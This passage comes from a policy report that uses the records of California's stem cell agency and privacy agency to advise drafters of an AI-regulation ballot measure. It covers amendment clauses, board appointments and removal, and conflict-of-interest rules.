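The next structural changes came in 2020, when CIRM needed new bonds and its supporters returned to voters with Proposition 14, which also rewrote the agency's rules. According to CIRM's *Prop 14 full text* (2025), the measure added board seats (including two for nurses), let the board recommend a member's removal, and doubled the minimum number of public meetings to four a year. It kept the seats for university executives that reviewers had criticized. Because the agency's supporters wrote the measure, they chose which reforms voters would see.

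### The CPPA under a looser clause

Legislators have mostly added to the CPPA's work. The Delete Act of 2023 put it in charge of registering data brokers, companies that sell data about people they have no direct dealings with. The act also requires the agency to run a single website where Californians can ask all data brokers to delete their data. The Opt Me Out Act of 2025 requires web browsers to offer a setting that tells businesses not to sell a user's data.

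SB 923, which the governor signed on September 27, 2026, shows how the clause helps repair a law. Businesses did not have to delete data about a consumer that they had obtained from someone else, and many routinely buy such data. The new law closes that gap from January 2027. It also requires online-only businesses to offer a web form or similar online method for privacy requests, where an email address used to be enough. The California Privacy Protection Agency sponsored the bill, according to its *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). Without the clause, a change this small would have needed a statewide vote.

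Business groups want limits on the agency. The California Chamber of Commerce argued in *California Privacy Protection Agency* (2025) that the CPPA's draft rules on automated decisions went beyond what voters had approved. It supported extra review of regulations that are very costly, overlap with other agencies' work, or cover new issues that legislators have not yet addressed. It also complained that Proposition 24's sponsors had undone the 2018 deal, under which only the attorney general would enforce the privacy law.

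A bill that imposed extra review on the CPPA alone would have to meet the purpose condition, and it would be hard to show that the bill strengthened privacy. A law that covered every state agency would be easier to defend. The CPPA already follows a 2011 law of this kind, which requires an economic assessment of any regulation with an impact above $50 million.

The looser clause has worked better so far, but the comparison is uneven. Legislators who wanted to change CIRM were usually trying to control it, while those who amended privacy law were often working with the CPPA. The looser clause would face a harder test if the legislature turned against the CPPA.

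### What to fix in the text

**Mission.** Courts judge amendments by a measure's purpose, so the text must state one clearly. It should name a result, such as preventing severe harm from AI, rather than a particular technology. Proposition 71 focused on stem cells, and CIRM could fund other research only if two-thirds of a scientific working group's quorum called it a vital opportunity. In 2020 sponsors had to ask voters to add genetics and personalized medicine, and to let a simple majority of the board approve such work. Proposition 24 never mentions AI, and CalChamber made that one of its main arguments against the CPPA's rules.

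Attempts to bring CIRM under closer legislative control began within two years of its creation. A drafter should therefore fix who appoints the board and forbid outsiders from instructing its members, as Proposition 24 does. But CIRM's record also shows that independence without scrutiny is dangerous. Proposition 71, which created CIRM, required only an annual financial audit, and SB 1064 later added performance audits. An AI measure should require both from the start.

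**Minimum funding.** CalChamber calls the budget the legislature's main way to check an agency, which is a good reason for an initiative to guarantee a minimum. The CPPA is guaranteed $10 million a year, which rises with the cost of living, and legislators decide on anything more. Cutting that minimum would amend the initiative, so the cut would have to further the measure's purposes.

### What to leave adjustable

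Numbers that define which AI models or developers the law covers will go out of date first. Proposition 71 handled a similar number well. It said that the time limit for extracting cells from embryos would "initially" be 8 to 12 days after cell division begins, and let the board change it later. CIRM's income-sharing rules work similarly. The statute gives the state 25 percent of a grantee's licensing revenue above $500,000, adjusted for inflation, but the board can change the formula by regulation when research needs require it. An AI measure could likewise set a starting threshold and let the agency revise it after public comment.

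**Staff numbers.** Nobody can predict in 2028 how many engineers an AI regulator will need in 2032. CIRM's limit of 50 employees lasted until 2010, when the agency had to make concessions on an unrelated subject to get it removed. The limit was also partly redundant, as California Stem Cell Report noted, because Proposition 71 already capped the operating budget.

**Board size.** CIRM's board had 29 members for sixteen years before it was enlarged. An AI commission might also want to add a seat, for expertise that its drafter had not thought of. But legislators who could set the number freely could add enough friendly members to outvote the rest. A safer clause would fix each appointing official's share of the seats and let the total vary within a range, perhaps from five to nine.

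These choices do not all need the same vote. SCOCAblog describes a criminal justice initiative that let legislators expand crime victims' rights by a simple majority but required three-fourths to reduce them. An AI measure could likewise require a simple majority to add duties, money or staff and a larger one to cut them. Seven-eighths of each house, which Micheli lists for Proposition 22, the 2020 measure on app-based drivers, would be too high because six senators could block a change that everyone else wanted.

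## Choosing the board and who can remove its members

An amendment clause determines who can change an agency's law, but the board decides how to apply it. The sponsors of Propositions 71 and 24 designed very different boards. Proposition 71 gave CIRM a large board, with seats reserved for universities, research institutes, companies and patient groups. The CPPA, created by Proposition 24, has five board members, whom elected officials choose and can dismiss at any time.

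### CIRM's reserved seats

Proposition 71 created 29 seats and set qualifications for each. In the table, "state officers" means the governor, lieutenant governor, treasurer and controller.

| Type of member | Seats | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| University of California campuses at Davis, Irvine, Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco | 5 | Each campus's chancellor |
| Other California universities | 4 | State officers, one each |
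| Nonprofit research institutes | 4 | State officers, one each |
| Life science companies | 4 | State officers, one each |
| Patient advocates for particular diseases | 10 | State officers, two each; the Assembly speaker and the Senate leader, one each |
| Chair and vice chair | 2 | The board, from the state officers' nominees |

Proposition 14 raised the number of board seats to 35 in 2020. The Institute of Medicine counted the four seats for other universities as University of California seats, but private universities can also hold them, and Stanford has. The criteria for these seats include more than $100 million a year in research grants and contracts (California Governor's Office, 2025). A university must also either rank in the national top ten for life science patents or have faculty who belong to the National Academy of Sciences.

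Members from University of California campuses and patient groups serve eight-year terms, and the others serve six-year terms. Members can serve at most two terms. No state officer chooses more than five of the original 29 members, and nobody can quickly replace a majority.

The design gave CIRM allies as well as scientific expertise, because every large research university and many patient groups had a reason to defend CIRM. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought this had suited an agency that began amid strong federal opposition to its work, and credited the stakeholder board with getting grants out quickly. One board member told the committee that members kept one another in check because their interests differed.

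The drawback was that most members had a stake in CIRM's decisions. Only the four company members did not, because their companies could not be doing stem cell research or seeking CIRM's money at the time of appointment. The Little Hoover Commission worried in its 2009 review that a board with so few disinterested members would seldom debate or dissent on major decisions. "They make proposals to themselves, essentially," said Harold Shapiro, the former Princeton president who chaired the Institute of Medicine's committee, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Stem Cell Agency Board Criticized For Conflicts Of Interest*. His committee was criticizing the board's structure, since it had neither looked for nor found misconduct by any member.

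As of 2012, according to the Institute of Medicine, other states that funded similar research had smaller boards, and most of those boards also included members from institutions that received grants.

| State program | Board size | Term in years | Sitting members from institutions that received grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 29 | 6 or 8 | 14 of 28 |
| New York | 13 | 3 | 4 of 9, on the funding committee |
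| Connecticut | 17 | 4 | 3 of 12 |
| Maryland | 15 | 2 | 7 of 15 |
| Texas (cancer research) | 11 | 6 | 0 of 11 |

The Texas case shows that keeping grantees off the board isn't enough. In late 2012, the state's institute disclosed that it had awarded $11 million to the company Peloton Therapeutics without scientific review of the proposal.

The Institute of Medicine recommended that most of CIRM's board members have no personal or professional stake in its work, that no institution have a guaranteed seat, and that terms be staggered. It wanted patient advocates to keep their influence through the working groups that review grants, but it wanted board members off those groups. It also advised against enlarging the board, but Proposition 14 enlarged it eight years later.

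Reserved seats would do more harm at a regulator than at CIRM, where the universities and patient groups at least want the agency to do its job well. A developer with a seat on an AI regulator's board would vote on the rules it must follow, and might prefer that the agency do very little.

### The CPPA's five appointees

The governor appoints the CPPA's chair and one other member. The attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker appoint one each. Under the text of Proposition 24 reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 24. Establishment of California Privacy Protection Agency*, appointees "should" be Californians with expertise in privacy, technology and consumer rights. A separate section requires members to have the qualifications, experience and skills to do the job, particularly in privacy and technology, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's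 *Board Handbook*. Under the measure, only whoever makes the appointment decides whether a candidate meets that requirement.

No company, university or advocacy group has a reserved seat, so the members' backgrounds depend on who appoints them. CalPrivacy describes the current five as a Berkeley law professor, a former chief executive who worked on data privacy, a lawyer who spent two decades on the legislature's staff, a civil liberties lawyer, and Mactaggart, the measure's sponsor. They serve part time, and the state pays them about $100 for each day of work.

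Board members "serve at the pleasure of their appointing authority" for no more than eight consecutive years, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They have no fixed term, and the appointing authority can replace them without a reason, notice or a hearing. The governor and any one of the other three appointing authorities could together replace a majority of the board in a day.

A speaker can replace a member whose vote they dislike. This is hard to reconcile with another part of Proposition 24, which tells members to remain free from outside influence and take no instructions.

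### Vinhcent Le's departure

Le joined the CPPA's first board in March 2021. CalChamber's *California Officials Announce Appointments to California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2021) names Anthony Rendon as the speaker involved in those appointments. Le led the drafting of the automated decision rules, which business groups and many legislators opposed. By early 2025, Robert Rivas had succeeded Rendon as speaker and had the power to keep or replace Le.

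The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) still listed Le as a member in its transcript of a meeting on January 27, 2025. In a letter dated February 19, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), members of the California Legislature greeted Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy scholar at Berkeley, as a board member. At the board's meeting on March 6, the chair, Jennifer Urban, welcomed Nonnecke warmly and said she was "taking over for Vinhcent Le," but gave no reason for the change, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025).

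In EPIC's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025), advocates wrote that Le "was unceremoniously removed." The Greenlining Institute, a racial equity group that had once employed him, linked his removal to calls from technology lobbyists. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* called him the board's most privacy-focused member. These groups all wanted stronger rules than the board adopted, and the timing is consistent with their suspicion but doesn't prove it. Outsiders have little evidence to go on because the law lets the speaker dismiss a member without cause, so the speaker never has to give a written reason.

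Le's vote alone would not have stopped the board from narrowing the rules that spring. The decision was unanimous, so with Le in his old seat the result would probably have been four to one. Losing the member who knew the draft best, just before its final revision, hurt the agency more than losing his vote.

His successor, Nonnecke, was also not simply an ally of industry. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* reported that Nonnecke worried companies might end up "writing the exam by which they're graded." In December 2025 Rivas filled the seat with Nicole Ozer, who had spent more than twenty years at the ACLU of Northern California. The ACLU of California had campaigned against Proposition 24. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that appointing a strong civil liberties advocate could significantly affect the agency's work. Any appointment can have that effect because the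 board has only five votes.

Other members have also joined and left the board. The table tracks each seat to November 2026, when the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) listed the current members.

| Who appoints | First member, 2021 | Later members | Member in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor (chair) | Jennifer Urban | None | Jennifer Urban |
| Governor | Chris Thompson, left December 2022 | Jeffrey Worthe | Jill Hamer, since August 2025 |
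| Attorney general | Angela Sierra | None | Alastair Mactaggart |
| Senate Rules Committee | Lydia de la Torre, left 2024 | None | Drew Liebert, since April 2024 |
| Assembly speaker | Vinhcent Le, left early 2025 | Brandie Nonnecke | Nicole Ozer, since December 2025 |

Eleven people have held five seats in less than six years, and only the chair has stayed throughout. Some departures were plainly voluntary. Thompson, for example, announced his at a board meeting and said he was proud of the board's work (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2022).

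De la Torre's departure is harder to classify. She had voted against advancing the automated decision rules. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Outgoing CPPA Board Member Discusses Rulemaking and Looming Privacy Issues* says she then resigned, while IAPP's *New CPPA Board member appointed* (2024) reported that her three-year term had ended. The Civil Code sets no three-year term. The board lost one opponent of the draft rules and then, within a year, their chief author. The turnover is therefore hard to read as a steady purge of one side, though the agency did lose experience in the middle of its most difficult project.

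### Sponsors who help run the agency

Both sponsors went on to help govern what they had created, though they got there differently.

Klein became CIRM's first chair under criteria set by his own measure, Proposition 71. The chair needed a documented history of stem cell research advocacy and experience of the legislative process, and the board had to consider candidates' knowledge of bond financing. Klein, a financier who had just campaigned for the measure, fitted these criteria closely. The measure also made the chair a paid employee and barred anyone who worked for an institution that might seek a grant from holding the post, which ruled out most of the scientists on the board. Klein served until 2011, when Jonathan Thomas succeeded him.

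Mactaggart sits on the CPPA's board because an attorney general chose him, not because Proposition 24 reserved him a seat, and an attorney general can remove him. Tom Kemp, the agency's executive director, also worked on the Proposition 24 campaign, as a full-time volunteer in 2020. Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, reported that Kemp announced in late November 2026 that he was leaving.

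An initiative's sponsor knows why each clause is there and has already shown the stamina to build something new. Both help in the first two or three years, when an agency has no staff or established routines. The Institute of Medicine credited CIRM's early speed partly to the concentration of authority in its chair.

But a sponsor is also likely to defend the original design. Klein led CIRM in 2009, when it rejected many of the Little Hoover Commission's proposed reforms as contrary to the measure he had championed. Critics had faulted both him and the agency for poor transparency almost from the start, so his reputation was tied to CIRM's.

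Mactaggart's record is some evidence against the usual worry that a sponsor will be a zealot. By Consumer Watchdog's account, he was the first member to argue that the draft automated decision rules went beyond the statute and burdened businesses too much. In April 2025 he warned his colleagues that "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties," according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). A board member who wrote the law does not have the last word on its meaning in court, because judges look for what voters understood from the text and the official guide. His colleagues may still have deferred to him, but business groups, legislators and the governor were making the same argument, so nobody can say how much his authorship influenced them.

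An AI measure should let its sponsor compete for a seat like anyone else, without describing a job that only the sponsor could fill. If it reserves a founding role, that role should expire after a year or two. A sponsor's investment in an AI company is a separate problem for the conflict rules.

### CIRM's chair and president

Proposition 71 also gave CIRM two leaders with overlapping jobs. The president, as chief executive, hires staff and prepares budgets. The chair manages the bond financing and cash flow, leads negotiations over intellectual property, and deals with legislators, Congress and the public.

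The Institute of Medicine described how the chair and president divided their work by 2012. The chief financial officer reported to the chair on external financing and to the president on internal accounts. The chair spoke to the public and the president to scientists. Twelve of 53 employees reported to the chair, although the measure made the president responsible for managing the staff. In a 2011 survey that the board commissioned, 90 percent of members thought the board was too involved in management.

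The Little Hoover Commission had already urged CIRM to end its "co-CEO management approach" and put the president in charge of all operations. It reasoned that a chair who helps run the agency cannot also supervise it independently. Instead, CIRM's internal policy made the chair responsible for supervising the annual financial plan, and the board added a second vice chair. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that CIRM had not been this flexible when it cited Proposition 71 against reforms that others proposed.

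CIRM also struggled to keep senior managers. Between 2006 and the committee's review, it had five permanent, interim or acting presidents, four chief scientific officers and four general counsels. Marie Csete, a chief scientific officer who left in 2009 after 14 months, said she had tried everything to bring about change from the inside. The committee was right to say only that the blurred roles "may" explain the turnover, since young agencies lose managers for many reasons.

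The CPPA has a simpler arrangement. Its part-time board hires an executive director to run the staff. The measure that created the agency gave the chair no operating duties, so the chair has less reason to compete with the director.

### What an AI regulator's board should look like

The Institute of Medicine found no data on the best size for a board. CIRM's large board suits a coalition, but a body that must decide cases and write rules needs fewer members. Five is workable, though the CPPA's record shows how much replacing one member can matter. With seven, each appointment would matter less, and three members could discuss a draft privately, since California's open-meeting law bars a majority from doing agency business out of public view.

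The measure should say that members "must" have expertise, and should name fields that will still matter in ten years, such as computer security, testing of complex systems, public safety and administrative law. SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have reserved board seats for industry. A regulator needs developers' knowledge, but it can get that from an advisory panel without giving developers votes. The Institute of Medicine proposed a similar panel for CIRM, made up mainly of scientific experts from outside California who could not receive CIRM grants. An AI panel could include academics, former laboratory employees and engineers from other industries where failures kill people.

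Lawyers have traditionally judged an agency's independence by whether politicians can fire its leaders without cause. Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that this test misses much of the danger, because well-funded industries can also press an agency through its budget, its officials' hopes of future jobs and the other bodies that check its work. She therefore looked at where an agency's money comes from, whom it may hire, what its staff may do after leaving, whether other officials can enforce the same law, and whether it can collect and publish information. Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz found in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies* (2013) that the federal agencies usually called independent have no single feature in common, not even protection from removal.

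By these measures, the CPPA is better protected than Le's departure suggests. It has a guaranteed minimum budget, a mission that legislators cannot easily weaken, and the attorney general as a second enforcer, but its board members are vulnerable to removal.

The argument for leaving elected officials free to remove board members without giving reasons is that voters can punish a governor or speaker but not a board member. A protected member can be lazy or captured, and impossible to remove. But elected officials can also restrain a regulator through amendments, public criticism and its budget above the minimum, all of which leave a record that dismissal without reasons does not.

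California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which voters created by initiative in 1974, is a tested alternative. It also has five members chosen by several elected officials, but they serve single four-year terms. The governor can remove a member only with the Senate's agreement, for reasons such as gross misconduct or substantial neglect of duty, and only after written notice and a chance to reply. An AI measure could copy that clause almost word for word, but it should say explicitly that disagreement over policy is not grounds for removal.

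Fixed terms may also help an agency survive a court challenge. Legislative leaders once appointed two-thirds of the California Coastal Commission and could dismiss their appointees at will. An appeals court ruled in 2002 that this gave legislators too much control over an agency that carries out the law. Legislators then gave their appointees fixed terms, and the state supreme court upheld the new arrangement in *Marine Forests Society v. California Coastal Commission* (2005). Legislative leaders choose only two of the CPPA's five members, so it is less exposed to this kind of challenge, but a drafter who gives them a majority should not also let them dismiss members at will. Federal disputes about the president's power to fire commissioners depend on the US Constitution's rules for the federal government, so they don't settle the question for a state.

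Staggered terms delay hostile officials from taking over a board but don't stop them. If seven members served four-year terms, with no more than two ending in any year, those officials would need two years to replace a majority. Neal Devins and David Lewis, in *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008), argued that as American parties have polarized, presidents have filled federal commissions with loyalists, so a president who waits long enough gets a commission that agrees with him. Longer terms would slow this further, but Article XX, section 16, of the state constitution appears to limit most terms set by statute to four years. CIRM's statute sets longer ones, but a drafter who wants to do the same needs a firm legal opinion first.

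An official who dislikes the agency can also leave a seat empty. Proposition 24 gave officials 90 days to make the first appointments, and they announced the board on March 17, 2021, almost exactly on time. An AI measure should set a deadline for every later vacancy and let the remaining members fill the seat temporarily if the official misses that deadline.

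## Writing conflict-of-interest rules

A board member has a conflict of interest when a private stake, financial or personal, could sway a decision. An agency's founding law can keep people with such stakes off the board, or it can allow them on and rely on recusal, where members stay out of decisions that affect their own interests. Proposition 71 relied on recusal, although most of CIRM's board members worked for or represented groups that wanted its money.

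### How Proposition 71 changed the ordinary law

Two California laws deal with most official conflicts of interest. The Political Reform Act, which voters passed in 1974, requires officials to disclose their finances publicly each year and stay out of decisions in which they have a financial interest. Section 1090 of the Government Code covers public contracts, and *Section 1090 Overview*, from the state's political ethics agency (FPPC), traces the case law behind it to 1851. CIRM's lawyer, Harrison (2013), explained in *Institute of Medicine Committee Report on CIRM* that if one board member has an interest in a contract, Section 1090 treats the whole board as interested and bars all of its members from considering the contract.

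CIRM could not have worked under that rule. A board that included a Stanford executive could never have given Stanford a grant. Proposition 71 therefore lifted section 1090 for CIRM's grants, loans and contracts, provided that the interested member stays out of the decision. Counsel Stack's *Public and Financial Accountability Standards* reproduces the current statute, which makes several other allowances:

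- Members may vote on awards to organizations in the same field as their employer.
- They may vote on research into a disease that they or their family suffer from, or for which they advocate.
- The board's adoption of general standards is exempt from the conflict rules.
- Holding a job at a university, research institute, company or advocacy group is not in itself incompatible with a seat on the board.

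The measure also exempted the outside scientists who score grant applications, because they only advise the board. Under the state's ordinary rule, Harrison noted, advisers count as public officials if the body they advise routinely accepts their recommendations over a long period without substantial changes. CIRM's board accepted 98 percent of its reviewers' decisions, according to a 2013 CIRM study cited in California Stem Cell Report's *California's $12 Billion Stem Cell Agency and Fresh Ruckus over Conflicts* (2021). Without the exemption, the reviewers would probably have had to publish their financial interests. CIRM instead collects this information privately and recruits reviewers from outside California, where they cannot receive its grants.

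An AI regulator would award few grants, but it would buy computing time, security tests and evaluations of AI models. If a board member owned part of a testing company, section 1090 could prevent the whole board from hiring that company. A drafter has no reason to exempt the board from this rule, since the agency could hire another company or the official who appointed the member could appoint someone else.

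### The share of awards that went to linked institutions

The usual figures come from David Jensen, the retired journalist who publishes California Stem Cell Report. He adds up all the money that went to institutions with a direct or indirect link to any past or present board member.

| Date of analysis | Total awards | Share to linked institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Not given | 92% |
| Early 2013 | $1.8 billion | About 90% |
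| September 2020 | $2.7 billion | 79%, or $2.1 billion, to 25 institutions |

The 2013 figure appears in a separate California Stem Cell Report article. Jensen attributes the later decline to a wider range of grantees. His method keeps counting an institution's awards after its representative leaves the board.

The high share is partly a result of how Proposition 71 was written. CIRM can pay only for research done in California, and the measure gave board seats to most of the large institutions able to do it. By 2020, Stanford ($388 million) and the University of California campuses at Los Angeles ($307 million), San Diego ($232 million), San Francisco ($199 million) and Davis ($143 million) had received 47 percent of all award money. These five would have won large awards from any competent stem cell agency, whoever sat on its board.

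The percentages therefore cannot show favoritism. A better test would compare how often linked and unlinked applicants with similar reviewer scores won grants, which Jensen's tally does not do.

The board's votes on "concept plans" are more telling. These plans set what a round of grants will pay for, who may apply and how much money is available, and members did not have to recuse themselves from voting on them. In 2009 they approved a $47 million program to recruit star scientists to California. All nine awards went to institutions that were or had been represented on the board. Members could not vote on grants to their own institutions, but the institutional members had all voted to create the program. The $50 million for a network of clinics went to five academic centers, all connected to board members.

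When CIRM's board approved the concept plan for a genomics program, no member had to sit out. When the board chose the winner two years later, in January 2014, conflicts and CIRM's rules left only seven of 29 members able to vote. They chose a group led by Stanford, 6 to 1, for a $40 million award. Recusal kept members out of the choice among applicants, but not out of the earlier decision about what the competition would be.

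### The Institute of Medicine's review

CIRM's board approved an outside review by the Institute of Medicine in August 2010 and paid $700,000 for it. According to California Stem Cell Report, directors hoped for a "gold standard" evaluation that would help them ask voters for more money.

The 13-member committee included experts in stem cell research, bioethics, finance and research administration. It sent CIRM 79 requests for data and reports, held three public meetings, and visited Stanford and the University of California campuses at Davis and San Francisco, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Data Sources and Methods*. It also interviewed officials, scientists and people who ran similar programs elsewhere.

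A questionnaire asked board members whether private interests influenced them. Only 12 of 29 replied, and most of those said no. The Institute of Medicine's *Summary of Questionnaires* (2013) warns that the answers cannot be considered representative. One member found it "hard to tell" because so many decisions were made in private. The survey is weak evidence either way, since members with something to hide had the least reason to answer.

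The Institute of Medicine committee published its report on December 6, 2012. It had not been asked to review past awards and did not, so it identified no specific cases of conflict, according to a press release quoted by California Stem Cell Report. Its argument was about the board's structure, and it drew on psychological research showing that people with a stake in a decision tend to favor themselves without meaning to and often can't see their own bias. On this view, honest board members who follow every rule can still make bad funding decisions.

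The committee also thought recusal worked less well as conflicts multiplied, and CIRM had many. Harrison told the board that in recent grant rounds each board member, staff member and scientific reviewer had to check more than 200 potential conflicts. Staff hid applicants' names from the board, gave each member a list of application numbers to avoid, and did not call conflicted members' names in roll-call votes. CIRM had spent a major part of its grant software money on building the system that generated these lists.

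Besides its proposals for a more independent board, the committee made two recommendations about conflicts:

- CIRM should recognize nonfinancial conflicts, such as a member's ties to patients with one disease. The committee accepted that excluding such members would lose valuable knowledge and could intrude on their medical privacy, so it asked for more flexible rules than automatic recusal.
- Scientific staff, reporting to the president, should manage grants and recommend which to fund. Board members would then set strategy without also choosing winners.

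### The board's response in 2013

CIRM's chair, Jonathan Thomas, proposed a plan within seven weeks. The 13 members appointed from institutions that received CIRM's money would voluntarily stop voting on any grants, including those to other institutions. The California State Controller's Office's *Comparison Chart* records that the board approved this in concept as a one-year trial. Patient advocates would still attend the closed meetings where scientists scored applications, but no longer vote.

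Thomas did not ask legislators or voters to change the board, telling the Sacramento Bee that this would take too long and that he wanted to put the conflict issues "to bed," according to California Healthline's *IOM Official Says CIRM's Plan To Reduce Conflicts of Interest Falls Short*. Harold Shapiro, who had chaired the review, said there was "certainly" a gap between the committee's recommendations and CIRM's response, and that he wished the agency had come closer.

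California Stem Cell Report compared the plan with each recommendation and found large omissions. The plan added no independent members to the board. Three other members with ties to grantees could still vote on grants to other institutions. Two were patient advocates who worked for grantee institutions, and the third chaired the University of California's Board of Regents. CIRM had no plans to deal with nonfinancial conflicts, and several board members strongly opposed doing so. All 29 members would keep voting on concept plans.

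The abstentions became a lasting arrangement. A smaller group, the Application Review Subcommittee, now approves awards in place of the full board. Francisco Prieto, a physician who served on the board from 2004, thought the subcommittee dealt with most of the problem. The reform took real power from members from universities and institutes, and he recalled that they were unhappy and felt like "spectators."

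But the members who remained also had conflicts. At the subcommittee's April 2022 meeting, 12 of its 19 members had a conflict on at least one of six applications, according to Capitol Weekly's *"Killer cells" and conflicts at California's stem cell agency*. Patient advocates also hold university jobs or run charities that universities fund.

### Individual cases

In 2007 John Reed, a board member who headed a research institute in La Jolla, tried to persuade CIRM's staff to reverse a decision that cost his institute a $638,000 grant. Robert Klein, then CIRM's chair, had suggested that he contact them. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces the Political Reform Act, warned Reed in 2009 that he had violated conflict-of-interest rules. Klein gave Reed this bad advice even though he had led the drafting of Proposition 71. An AI regulator should have its members take conflict-of-interest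 questions to a lawyer, not the chair.

The other well-known case involved Alan Trounson, CIRM's president. In 2012 the board awarded $40 million to StemCells, Inc., although reviewers had twice rejected one of its two applications. Klein, who had left the board the year before, lobbied his former colleagues for the company. In 2014, seven days after Trounson left CIRM, StemCells named him to its board. He had not told CIRM that he was considering the post. The company paid him $443,500, including stock options, over about two years.

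CIRM investigated and found no evidence that Trounson had tried to influence action on the company's behalf during the previous month. CIRM called its own inquiry "severely" limited, and the awards dated from 2012. In February 2015 the FPPC told Trounson that it had "insufficient evidence" of a violation.

Under a policy CIRM's board adopted in September 2014, employees should tell the agency's lawyers once they begin job discussions with a company that has or is applying for CIRM funding, and they may not take part in decisions about that company. The policy does not bar them from taking the job.

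Several less prominent cases came to light over the years.

| Year | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Medical school deans on the board signed letters supporting grant applications | CIRM voided applications from ten researchers seeking $31 million, and blamed its employees |
| 2011 | The chair of the grant review group had published with a consultant named in an application | He resigned, and CIRM told the legislature |
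| 2013 | A scientist reviewed genomics applications despite a conflict | Another reviewer pointed it out, and CIRM repeated the review |
| 2022 | Ysabel Duron, a patient advocate, voted for an $8 million award despite a conflict | She reported herself to the FPPC, and the board planned to vote again |

Duron's case shows how small and indirect a conflict can be. She ran a nonprofit for Latino cancer patients that received $212,000 over four years through Stanford's cancer institute. The $8 million was for a company, but $423,500 of it would pay for work at Stanford. Staff had warned her about the application, but at the meeting they presented the items out of agenda order and called her name by mistake, and she voted. Her vote did not change the result.

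These cases mostly concern carelessness, and neither CIRM nor the FPPC found in any of them that a member had taken money for a vote. But they contradict Thomas's 2019 statement to directors that the problem had "always been just perceived."

### What Proposition 14 changed

CIRM's directors discussed their conflict rules in May 2019, when Klein was preparing a new bond measure. Some regretted losing the knowledge of members who could not vote, and some feared that looser rules would put voters off. The directors took no action on conflicts, and Klein wrote the measure.

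His text mostly changed the law in the board's favor. Proposition 71 had exempted "standards" from the conflict rules without defining them. Proposition 14 says that standards include strategic plans, concept plans and research budgets, and an annotated copy of the measure on CIRM's website explains that members need not recuse themselves from decisions on these. This settled the question raised by the recruitment and genomics programs, in members' favor. The measure also lets members vote on awards to for-profit competitors of their employers, whereas the old wording mentioned only nonprofits.

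Proposition 14 requires the board to update its conflict standards every four years, in line with those of the National Academy of Sciences, but only "at its discretion," a phrase that CIRM's *Board Bylaws* (2024) repeat. That discretion would make it hard for a critic to persuade a court that the board had broken its duty.

An appointment in January 2021 tested the new arrangements. The University of California, San Diego, appointed Larry Goldstein, a scientist who had received about $22 million from CIRM, to the agency's board, making him the first grantee to join it. CIRM said he had stepped away from all but one research project, did not intend to seek CIRM money for that project, and could not apply for more grants. Aaron Levine, who had served on the Institute of Medicine's committee, called him "in many ways, an inspired choice" but thought the appointment would prolong the agency's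 problem with public perception.

Later that year a board subcommittee voted unanimously to delete a bylaw that made members with a financial conflict leave the room when the board discussed certain applications. The staff's only explanation was that meetings had become remote, according to Capitol Weekly's *Stem cell agency seeks to weaken conflict-of-interest rules*. CIRM called the change procedural because conflicted members still could not vote or comment. City attorneys elsewhere in California were telling local officials with conflicts that they had to leave meetings even when those were online. The change then went to the full board for approval, but it did not need approval from legislators or voters because the rule was in the bylaws, not the statute.

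The basic design has survived. CIRM's board still includes executives from university campuses (*ICOC Members and Alternates*, 2025). Dan Bernal, a vice chancellor at the University of California, San Francisco, holds the patient-advocate seat for HIV/AIDS, so a member can still speak for patients while working for a leading grantee.

CIRM does at least keep good records. The law requires it to list each member's votes and recusals in its minutes. CIRM's *Minutes for 01 29 26 ICOC Meeting* (2026) show, for example, that the vice chair did not vote on her own 3 percent raise. Anyone can use these records to check the board. In 2018, the San Francisco Chronicle used them to count about 1,770 abstentions since 2006 because of reported financial conflicts.

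### The CPPA's rules

The CPPA has no reserved seats and does not fund the businesses it regulates, so its conflict rules are shorter. The ordinary conflict laws apply to its members without CIRM's exemptions. Proposition 24 also forbids members to do anything incompatible with their duties or to hold an incompatible occupation, paid or unpaid, but it does not define "incompatible." Members serve part time and need other income, so a drafter should give examples of prohibited jobs.

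For one year after leaving, members may not work for a business that faced a privacy enforcement action or lawsuit under the act during their service or in the five years before their appointment. For two years, they may not represent anyone for pay in order to influence a matter before the agency.

Nothing comparable to CIRM's list of individual cases has emerged at the CPPA, but the agency is much younger and its members have no grants to steer toward an employer. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how well these rules work when members face serious conflicts.

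### Financial stakes in AI companies

CIRM's staff rules are a better model than its board rules. Staff may not hold an interest in a company that spends more than 5 percent of its research budget on stem cells. They must also stay out of decisions on a former employer's grant or loan for a year after leaving that employer.

A rule on the most advanced AI models might apply to only five companies, so a board member with shares in one of them would have a stake in almost everything an AI regulator did, including its general rules. Recusal would therefore fail, and the measure should bar people who own such shares from the board. It should also leave out CIRM's exemption for standards, which at a regulator would cover the most important decisions.

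The rules should require members to dispose of shares in private companies before they take office, because a promise to sell afterward may be impossible to keep. An employee or early investor often cannot sell without the company's consent, and nobody knows what the shares are worth until the next sale. A blind trust doesn't solve this, because the member knows what went into it and the trustee may be unable to sell. The requirement should also cover options, promised shares, stakes held through venture funds, and the holdings of a spouse or partner. Broad index funds should be exempt, or almost anyone with a pension would be ineligible.

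This rule would deter some of the best-qualified candidates, because they hold shares worth millions and few will give them up for a part-time post that pays $100 a day. The board would lose some people with recent experience of the leading laboratories, but the agency could still consult them as unpaid advisers whose interests it publishes.

### Former employees and funded researchers

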